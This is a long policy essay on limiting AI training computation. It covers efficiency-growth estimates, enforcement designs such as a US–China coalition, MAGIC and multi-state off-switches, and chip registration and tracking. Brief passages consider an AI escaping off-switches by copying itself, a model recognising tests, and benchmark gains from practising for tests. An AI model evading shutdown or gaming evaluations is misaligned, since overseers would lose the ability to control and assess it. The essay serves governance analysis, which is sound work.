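Ten to a hundred times as much computation went into the frontier models of 2025 as a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow, according to Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Suppose that a dangerous system would need 10^26 FLOP today, which gives the limit a 100-fold margin. If the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the system needs 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. A legal run becomes large enough to build it when *g*^*t* = 100, which happens after

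*t* = ln 100 / ln *g* years.

Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. The last two columns of the table show the limit that would be needed after two years to rule out the same systems as a limit of 10^24 FLOP does today, and how long 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take to reach that limit.

| *g* per year | A 100-fold margin lasts | Equivalent limit after two years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
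|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | about 200 days |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | about 50 days |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP | about 7 days |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | about 12 hours |

At the two higher rates, the equivalent limit falls below 10^22 FLOP within two years, so the ban would have to cover runs that MIRI's draft allows anyone to do without permission. With a higher starting limit of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the American bill's temporary pause would begin, the margin would be only tenfold and would last half as long.

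Cheaper chips let more actors afford the operations a system needs, though they don't reduce the number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate and with a *g* of 3, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in three and a half years.

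### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted two standard collections of text. Ho and colleagues started from an established formula for a model's prediction error:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

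Here *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, they let *N* and *D* count for more each year, as though newer models were larger than they are and had seen more data, and estimated the yearly growth that best fitted the results. They found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a *g* between 1.8 and 5.3.

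The figure of 6 is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper from the research group Epoch AI, which combined many tests of ability into one score. The paper assumes that a model's score equals *k* × log(compute) + *b*, where *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. If multiplying computation by ten adds 10 points, and models a year newer score 7.8 points higher with the same computation, then the year's better methods are worth multiplying computation by 10^0.78, or about six.

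MIRI published the highest estimates the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, finds the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly saving in computation. The median saving is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is 57, which the title rounds up to 60.

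Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba support a figure in this range. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with about a tenth of the training computation. At that pace, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly 40-fold a year. Training the newer model took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's proposed limit.

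The slopes behind MIRI's estimate range from about 2 times a year for one score to about 30,000 for another. The higher figure overstates progress because Grok 3, the first model to reach that score, used a lot of computation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. Removing Grok 3 and another suspect model lowers the weighted average to 44 and leaves the median at 16. MIRI's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

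Epoch AI's paper has a different weakness. Its result depends heavily on *k*, which it estimates from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. When Epoch AI's researchers tried a method like MIRI's as a check, they got a median of about 10.

The estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining and text prediction. MIRI looked at later models and included gains from training after pretraining, some of which may come from practising for the tests. It also counted models that had learned from stronger ones, which Epoch AI's main calculation left out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the researchers behind the lower estimates, gives a guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He admits that one of his papers wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time,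 and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what he had estimated.

The most relevant rate for a limit on AI depends on whether anyone has already built what the limit is meant to prevent. MIRI measures the rate at which latecomers catch up, which is higher because they can copy. That is the right rate for abilities that today's largest models already have. Developers of the first superintelligence would have none to copy, so the margin against it should shrink more slowly.

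Rule writers cannot wait for researchers to agree on *g*, and an estimate that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high. If they plan for a *g* of 3 and the true figure is 16, their margin runs out in the second year instead of the fifth, and they may not notice until someone has built the system. If they plan for 16 and the true figure is 3, they forbid a lot of harmless work, but they can raise the limit later.

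### Whether a limit would slow the research

Researchers need computation to test new methods, so a strict enough limit might reduce *g* by itself. To find out, Barnett examined 36 innovations that developers had used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation in the experiments that introduced each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

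One of the 36 was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of what a developer could use without permission under MIRI's draft. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that researchers could keep improving models even if the world's supply of computation stopped growing.

Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failures and most later tests on large models, so the true amounts of computation were higher. But researchers short of computation would learn to use less.

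There is also evidence that a limit would slow progress more than Barnett's count suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. That gain grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore be the growing benefit of one old idea as developers trained larger models. If so, progress would slow once a limit stopped models from growing. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models depend on extending the trend to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

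A ban on research could reduce *g* further if people obeyed it. Cutting *g* from 6 to 1.5 would make a 100-fold margin last eleven years instead of two and a half. The margin would last through a thirty-year halt only if efficiency improved by no more than about 17% a year. A single discovery could use up much of the margin. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to thirteen years of progress at 17% a year.

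Officials would also have to restrict work on training data, not just algorithms. Epoch AI's review suggests that much of the recent improvement came from better training data, and MIRI's draft includes selecting and generating data among the methods it would control.

### Gains that the limit does not count

Like perplexity, training computation does not measure the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer. This extra reasoning can be inexpensive. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites an experiment in which language models found working ways to break into software for about $24 each.

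Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that much longer reasoning might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. But if longer reasoning made an otherwise legal model dangerous, inspectors would have to check whether people were training models on the chips and also what else they were using them for.

Models learn to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. MIRI's draft counts this as training and limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, that is a tenth of one per cent of the pretraining computation, so the limit would rule out the most intensive reinforcement learning. Smaller amounts can still improve a model substantially. Epoch AI cites research in which individual techniques applied after pretraining usually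 gave the same improvement as 5 to 30 times more training computation. Read literally, the draft's limit also applies to each run separately, so a developer could train the same model several times and stay under it each time. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but only if they knew about them.

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the computation. The official computing total for the small model normally leaves out the computation used for the large one. Dozens of models above MIRI's limit are already in circulation, and developers could use distillation to transfer much of those models' ability to models below the limit.

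But distillation cannot take a model far beyond its teacher, so it does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones. This is a reason to set a limit early, because every stronger model that developers release before then gives later models a better teacher.

### Lowering the limit, testing models or restricting research

The obvious response to falling computing requirements is to lower the limit at the same rate. Most people would lose little at first, since they could keep using existing AI, though they would go without the better models developers might have built. Universities and small companies would soon need permission for work they can now do freely, and if the limit kept falling, it would eventually apply to owners of ordinary computers.

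Lowering the limit also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained legally. Barnett notes that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a government might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy even if it had done so. The limit therefore has to fall before a legal training run can produce a dangerous model, even though there may be no sign yet that one will.

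Tests of ability could catch some of what a computing limit misses, including gains from longer reasoning and better data, as long as the model did not recognise the test. MIRI's draft would let the coalition's technical body examine a model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and Miotti's would leave governments free to add limits based on test scores. The technical body could also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and these exemptions would be easier to justify if tests had shown the model to be harmless. Testing would cause delays for users, who might also lose a product they relied on if a later test went badly.

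A ban on research would let a limit last longer without falling as far, so it would intrude less on people who own a few chips. The main drawback for users is that AI would get cheaper much more slowly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* quotes researchers who found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After they allowed for competition and cheaper hardware, better methods accounted for a factor of about 3. A ban would stop most of the gains from better methods, and MIRI's draft would also forbid designing more efficient AI chips.

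MIRI's draft combines all three measures, which makes sense given how little anyone knows about *g*. If some banned research continued, inspectors might see its effects in the medium-sized runs they approved, and officials could then lower the limit. They would have to act quickly, because if *g* were 16 and they waited for a yearly meeting, as in Miotti's treaty, a legal run could become equivalent to one 16 times larger. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

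## Choosing who enforces the limit

MIRI's draft gives two governments the power to change the limit. Other proposals would give that power to a single international laboratory, to whoever owns the first AGIs, or to a large group of states that share an off-switch. Some people would rely on better defences instead of an enforcer.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. It sets policy, controls the budget and appoints the head of the technical body, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto what the technical body does. Other states that join have to obey the rules but have no vote, though the council can invite some to its discussions.

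The technical body coordinates inspections, but the United States and China also watch each other with their own intelligence services. The design relies on their rivalry, because officials in each country would look hard for the other's violations even if no one asked them to.

The effect of a disagreement depends on the decision. A medium-sized training run needs approval from both countries, so a dispute stops it. An emergency cut in the limit also needs both, so a dispute brings back the old, looser limit after thirty days. The draft also requires the council's approval for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Read literally, the consensus rule would let China block an inspection in China and the United States block one at home. The other side would then have to rely on its spies or leave the agreement.

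The two powers could also agree to break the limit together, which would be a worse failure. No other government could outvote them, and most would depend on them for AI chips.

The United States and China could start the agreement by themselves, but it would need more members to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that refused to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts inspections through a three-way agreement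 with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The halt could end once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and the world had a jointly monitored project to develop AI cautiously. An older proposal would set up such a project at the start.

### One project that may go further

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place allowed to train the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a computing limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. Governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs, which should be easy at first because these companies already track what their customers run. Member states would check one another's enforcement and later add a directory of AI chips and controls on exporting them.

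MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would slowly move on to stronger systems if they succeeded, or stop and wait for a breakthrough if they failed. They would work in separate groups on computers not connected to the internet, and the project would monitor their private lives for signs of disloyalty. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and staff could not take similar jobs after they left.

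*Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC with a global cap on computation, says the project would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. Whether the oversight was democratic would depend on how members voted and whether they could overrule the scientists, but Hausenloy and colleagues set no rules for either. They also expect security to limit who can work on the project. As a compromise, they propose that as many states as possible obey the moratorium while a small, vetted group does the research. Most members would then have to trust that group's account of what it had built.

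MAGIC might fail to keep its work secret. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the military hid the project from the public better than from the Soviet Union, which received details of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs and other spies. A thief who copied MAGIC's best model would have an AI that nobody else outside MAGIC could match.

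Anyone who took over MAGIC from within would have the long lead that allows an attacker to win in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, and every other developer would be forbidden to catch up. Hausenloy and colleagues consider splitting the work among fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, mainly because a variety of approaches might speed up safety research. The laboratories could also notice if one of them went wrong, but each would be another place to steal from.

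### A club of AGI owners

If several states or firms already had AGI, they could enforce a limit on newcomers without founding an institution. This is the moratorium Herd hopes for. The owners would have their systems search satellite images, electricity records and chip sales for signs of a new project, and would decide among themselves how to respond. They could act quickly because only a handful would have to agree.

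The arrangement assumes that the AIs obey their owners and that no owner is stronger than all the others combined. If one member has 40% of the club's total power and two others have 30% each, the two can restrain the strongest by acting together. If the strongest member's share grows to 55%, they can't, and the world becomes unipolar, with the other members able only to advise.

It is harder to decide whether the limit should apply to the club's own systems. If members freeze their AI at its present level, a newcomer who secretly reaches that level will match them, and members may become less able to detect the next one as methods of hiding improve. If they exempt themselves, they can stay ahead, but the limit no longer protects anyone from an accident or a betrayal inside the club, where the most powerful systems are.

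Members could instead keep their general-purpose AI below the limit and improve only specialised systems for monitoring. These would be strong in one respect and so would pass Aguirre's test for a tool. But each member would have to let the others inspect its systems to show that it was improving nothing else, and a system that is good at finding hidden computers may also be good at breaking into them.

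AI companies have taken some small steps towards inspecting one another. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. In *AI #189*, he also lists a $5 million to $20 million prize from the grant-maker SFF for helping laboratories inspect each other. These measures could show whether known companies keep their promises, but not whether someone else has started a secret project. A group of companies that agreed to keep out newcomers would also look a lot like a cartel.

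The club has no good answer to a newcomer who succeeds in building AGI. Admitting the newcomer rewards the violation and encourages the next one, but refusing means confronting an opponent with AGI. Nuclear powers have lived with this problem, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have the weapons. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number low. But they consider a single superintelligence built outside an agreement about as dangerous as a thermonuclear war, and by that standard a club that let in four newcomers would have failed.

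### Off-switches in many hands

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would concentrate AI development as MAGIC does, but give outsiders the means to stop it. It would work as follows:

1. States create an organisation with a strong executive, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. Member states can block some of its main decisions, and a parliament can dismiss its leaders.
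2. The organisation gathers most of the world's AI chips into a few monitored sites, far from cities, and tracks new chips from the factory to those sites.
3. Only these sites may do AI research above a computing threshold, which falls as methods improve. States can use the resulting AI for approved purposes, and the organisation monitors everything it does in the outside world.
4. If a state breaks the rules, the organisation cuts off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing. Each step needs more votes than the one before.
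5. Members also hold remote off-switches for the chips. A large enough minority, perhaps 30%, can use them even if the organisation objects.
6. If all this fails, a state with the weapons to do so can attack a site on its own.

MSADS would separate the power to build AI from the power to stop it, and spread the power to stop it more widely. This protects against tyranny, because states that can only switch a system off cannot use it to rule anyone. The table shows how the off-switch would work in an organisation with 40 members, each with one vote.

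| Share of members needed | States that can shut a project down | States that can protect it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 37 |
| 30% | 12 | 29 |
| 60% | 24 | 17 |

With a threshold of 30%, a government would have to win over or intimidate 28 others to protect a dangerous project, but only 11 others to blackmail the organisation. Raising the threshold makes blackmail harder but makes it easier to protect a dangerous project, so no threshold prevents both.

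Members voting on the switch would also have to know when to use it. The organisation would control the best AI and most of the information about it, so it could hide abuses. If hospitals and power grids in the member states ran on the organisation's chips, members would hesitate to turn those chips off even if they discovered an abuse. The switch itself would have to work against the most capable system in the world, which might find a flaw in it or copy itself to machines that had no switch.

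The option of attacking a site is meant to be the final check on the organisation, because a member with missiles could act alone, without anyone's permission. Protection against tyranny would therefore ultimately rest with a few military powers, much as it does now. This means MSADS guards better against an open seizure of power than against a slow one, and protects small states less than the voting rule suggests.

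It could also take a long time to set up. France proposed the coal and steel community in May 1950, and its institutions started work in August 1952, about 27 months later. That was fast, and it involved only six member states, but if the computation needed for a given ability falls 16-fold a year, a 100-fold margin lasts only about 20 months.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a simpler switch that is off by default. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI chips with a component that stopped them unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could not stop one country's data centres and leave another's running. This would make it hard to exempt armies, which Buterin thinks are the most likely to cause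 a disaster.

Under this rule, any of the three bodies can stop everything by withholding its signature. If each has an independent 20% chance of ignoring a real emergency, the chance that all three ignore it is 0.8%. But if each also has a 5% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown is about 14% per year. Both figures would change if one government controlled more than one of the bodies.

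Buterin would use the switch to cut the world's available computation by 90–99% for a year or two in a crisis. He regards it as a stopgap because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

### Strong defences and no enforcer

Buterin wants people to use the time to build better defences. He calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and choosing versions that don't give a central authority more power. He objects to a global enforcer partly because a central authority can itself be the source of danger.

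Courts could handle some of the enforcement through liability. Buterin would make an AI's users liable for the harm it does, along with the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He also suggests holding the owners of any equipment an AI hacks partly liable, which would encourage everybody to secure their machines. Liability needs no inspectors, but a court can act only after the damage is done, and it can't do much to a foreign army.

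He illustrates d/acc with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filtered air already reduces the spread of disease, and about 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when a pocket tester detects the virus. The outbreak dies out because each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each case would otherwise infect five people, filtered air cuts this to 2.4, and people's precautions cut it by another 60%, to 0.96. The outbreak then shrinks. If each case would otherwise infect ten people, the same defences leave 1.92, and the outbreak keeps growing. Small differences between attack and defence can therefore decide the outcome.

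To suffice without an enforcer, defences would also have to fail extremely rarely. As with AGI owners, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe rises with the number of groups that might cause one. If their attempts succeed or fail independently, keeping that chance below 1% means defences can fail only about once in 1,000 attempts when there are ten attempts a year, and about once in 100,000 when there are a thousand. Defences have to be this reliable against every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of, and they have to be in place before the attackers are ready.

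Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. They give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could use AI to find weaknesses before anyone has repaired them.

Buterin is more hopeful about computer security. He is betting about 90% of his wealth that AI will not destroy the security of cryptocurrencies and will end up favouring defenders, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find weaknesses, then repair them. There is some evidence that they may have time to do so. The article reports that in July, Kimi K3, an openly released Chinese model, scored 32.2% on a test of offensive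 hacking run by British and American government testers, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%. This gap helps defenders only if the companies that own the closed models give them access first, and the July attack on Hugging Face began inside one of those companies.

A bet on software is also weak evidence about biology, because engineers can repair a program everywhere within days but can't do the same with people's lungs. D/acc can also work alongside a limit. A limit reduces the number of actors who can attack, and better defences reduce each attack's chance of success, so each leaves less for the other to prevent.

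### Leaders who freeze their own lead

An obvious objection to a limit set by the leading powers is that it keeps them in the lead. Under MIRI's draft, countries that had already trained models above the limit could go on using them, but other countries could not train their own. The leaders would also make a sacrifice, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. But stopping is easier for a country that is already ahead than for one that is still catching up.

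MAGIC would widen the gap between its own AI and everybody else's, and would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the project's first products to be scientific results, such as medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another country. If its general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would divide the economic gains fairly. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the world trade rules on patents as a precedent, because they have allowed poorer countries to produce lifesaving drugs. The same rules extended drug patents to many of those countries, which then had to campaign for exceptions.

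Some of these benefits are easier to take away than others. A country that has the formula for a drug can't be made to give it back, but it can lose access to a model on another country's computers as soon as the two governments quarrel. States without AI would therefore do well to ask for knowledge, equipment and votes before they accept a promise of future services.

MSADS would go further by giving each country a quota of computing power based on its population and needs. Under a quota based on population alone, a country with 18% of the world's people and 2% of its AI chips would get nine times its current share. The countries that have the chips now would have to give up the difference, so they are least likely to sign the fairest version.

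Even a generous arrangement could leave individuals with unequal rights. In October, iProUP reported that Buterin had warned people might become second-, third- or fourth-class citizens whose access to AI depended on their credentials and nationality. He thought restricting what a model can do was much less harmful than restricting who can use it, and he praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. For the same reason, he would rather limit every country equally than have the United States win the race and then dictate terms to China.

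### How the five compare

| Enforcer | Speed of response | Resistance to capture | Fairness to states without AI | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China coalition | Immediate for thirty days, then subject to two vetoes | Good against either power, poor against both together | No vote, but access to existing AI | Two states to begin with, nearly all in the end |
| MAGIC | Immediate inside the project, slower outside | Poor, since one theft or takeover could be enough | A promised share of the benefits | Every state able to host a rival project |
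| Club of AGI owners | Fast | Poor if one member outgrows the rest | Whatever the members choose to give | A handful of owners |
| MSADS | Fast once 30% of members agree | Better against an open takeover than a slow one | Votes and quotas, if the leaders accept them | Every state with many AI chips |
| d/acc | Slow to build, then needs no decision | Good, since there is no centre to seize | Good if the defences are cheap | Nobody, but most people must adopt the defences |

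The US–China coalition has the best chance of starting in time, because it needs the fewest signatures and relies on governments that already exist and control most of the relevant technology. Its worst weakness is that the two powers could break the limit together. Giving other states off-switches would reduce that risk, and the coalition could do this without moving the world's chips to a few sites. But the US and China would have to let smaller countries shut down American and Chinese data centres, and neither has an obvious reason to agree unless it fears the other's AI more than it values its own.

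## Finding and counting the chips

Whoever enforces a computing limit has to know who owns the chips. Inspectors could search for data centres or track the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on tracking chips. Only a few companies can make the chips, but companies can build data centres almost anywhere, and better methods of training across several sites will let several small centres do the work of a large one.

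### A handful of factories

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can produce the type that most AI chips use. Those plants need machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, all of which are made by the Dutch company ASML. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and two or three companies dominate that market.

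Article VI of MIRI's draft would put monitors at every stage of production, from making the processors and memory to assembling the servers, and would track each new chip until it reached a registered site. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's consent. Chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country had left the agreement. The council could also cap yearly production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips.

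Monitoring several stages of production lets inspectors check one company's figures against another's. A chip factory starts with discs of silicon called wafers, each with room for dozens of large chips, some of which turn out faulty. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each and reports that 420,000 chips, or 70%, work. If the true share is 75%, the plant has failed to report 30,000 working chips. Inspectors might not notice, because the share of working chips varies anyway. But if each finished chip needs six stacks of memory, somebody must also have bought 180,000 extra stacks, and those sales should appear in the memory makers' records.

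A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for watching factories. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and to weigh or X-ray large vehicles as they left. Chips are much easier to carry out than missiles, so inspectors would have to count them inside the plant.

### Registering the chips that already exist

Factory counts miss every chip made before the monitors arrive. Article V therefore gives each country 120 days to find its existing clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and the country must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as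 working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't report good chips as scrap and keep them.

The rule also covers chips in separate buildings if a fast connection links them or if they work together on one job. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they are and let inspectors in. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

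Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The times in the table are for an owner who uses 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, so each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Inspectors should assume that a violator would be at least this efficient.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering it | How hard it is to find |
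|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

The targets roughly match the time each cluster would need for a forbidden training run, except at the largest size, where the owner of 100,000 chips could finish a run at MIRI's limit on the first morning. The targets conflict with the 120-day deadline in Article V, because Scher and colleagues don't expect authorities to have found the smallest clusters until the second year.

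Most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so a register could list most of them within days. Listing the rest would take much longer, and inspectors would need a way to estimate how many were still unlisted.

### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium to see whether any has disappeared. The equivalent sum for chips is

unexplained remainder = (chips made + imported − exported − destroyed) − chips counted by inspectors.

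Suppose a country has made or imported the equivalent of 1,050,000 H100s, exported 150,000 and destroyed 80,000. It should have 820,000 left, but inspectors count only 800,000. The missing 20,000 could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. If a dangerous system needed 10^26 FLOP, they could train it in 58 days.

The missing chips might not exist, though. If the estimate of chips made and imported could be wrong by 3% in either direction, the error is larger than the remainder, and the country may have hidden anywhere from zero to about 50,000 chips. With that margin of error, even a remainder of zero would not show that the country had hidden no chips. To be sure that nobody could secretly perform 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 32 of the 820,000 chips. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, they could leave about 3,200 chips, or 0.4% of the total, unaccounted for.

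A chip inventory is much better at ruling out a large secret project than a small one. The inventory also has to become more accurate as developers find more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a dangerous system fell from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, inspectors could tolerate only a hundredth as many missing chips.

If inspectors recorded the serial number of every new chip at the factory, they wouldn't have to estimate how many there should be, and they could ask an owner to show them a particular chip. For older chips, inspectors would have to rely on several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors.

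Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of these records, since companies would not want to hand over all of them. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance drops to 26%. Sampling works only if inspectors can recognise a false record, perhaps by visiting the buyer. China would probably insist on seeing more than a sample, because an American company designs most of the chips and the US government could easily gain access to its records.

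### Chips that have already disappeared

American export controls test how well governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. They do not explain how they arrived at this tenfold range. But even 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days if they were all in one data centre. Smuggled chips are more likely to be spread among many buyers, who would have to cooperate or sell their chips before they could be used together.

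In the best-known recent case, authorities suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so a Chinese company could use restricted chips that never enter China.

This makes claims about Chinese models hard to interpret. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. If DePue is right, the companies might have used smuggled chips, rented ones or both. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and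 a third by the end of 2027.

Smuggling shows that governments lose track of chips when they check only the first sale. It's weaker evidence against MIRI's register, because the register would cover chips for as long as they worked and China's own police would help look for them. But a Chinese owner who bought smuggled chips would have little reason to declare them if it meant losing them or going to prison. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy chips from their owners, or let the owners keep them at a monitored site with cheap electricity. China would also have to admit how many chips it had obtained despite American controls.

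### Chips that report where they are

Inspectors could visit chips less often if the chips could prove their location. To do this, a chip would carry a secret key and use it to answer messages from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the server waits for an answer. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres from there. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds.

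A slow answer proves little, because networks are often slow. A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is near the server, unless someone has extracted the chip's key and put it in another machine nearby. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats key extraction as the main security problem. It also notes that, unlike an inspection, the check can reveal a chip's general location without foreigners entering the building.

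Existing chips don't have the software needed for location checks. Manufacturers could include it in updates that owners want for other reasons, but owners could refuse the update. Scher and colleagues also doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a government. They cite an estimate that chip designers would need two to five years to develop a version secure enough for use between rival states. If authorities already knew where the chips were, technicians might be able to add the equipment in another year or two. For now, location checks would be more useful against smugglers than against a cheating government. According to Tang, a bill before the US Senate would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips.

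Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia, a location check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia.

### The American rule on rented chips

The US government tried to close this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that was released on 16 November and took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau, Russia, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes.

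The rule addresses a trade that developed in response to the earlier controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, and their data centres rented the chips to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these four countries or to Brazil, unless they are going to a company headquartered in the United States.

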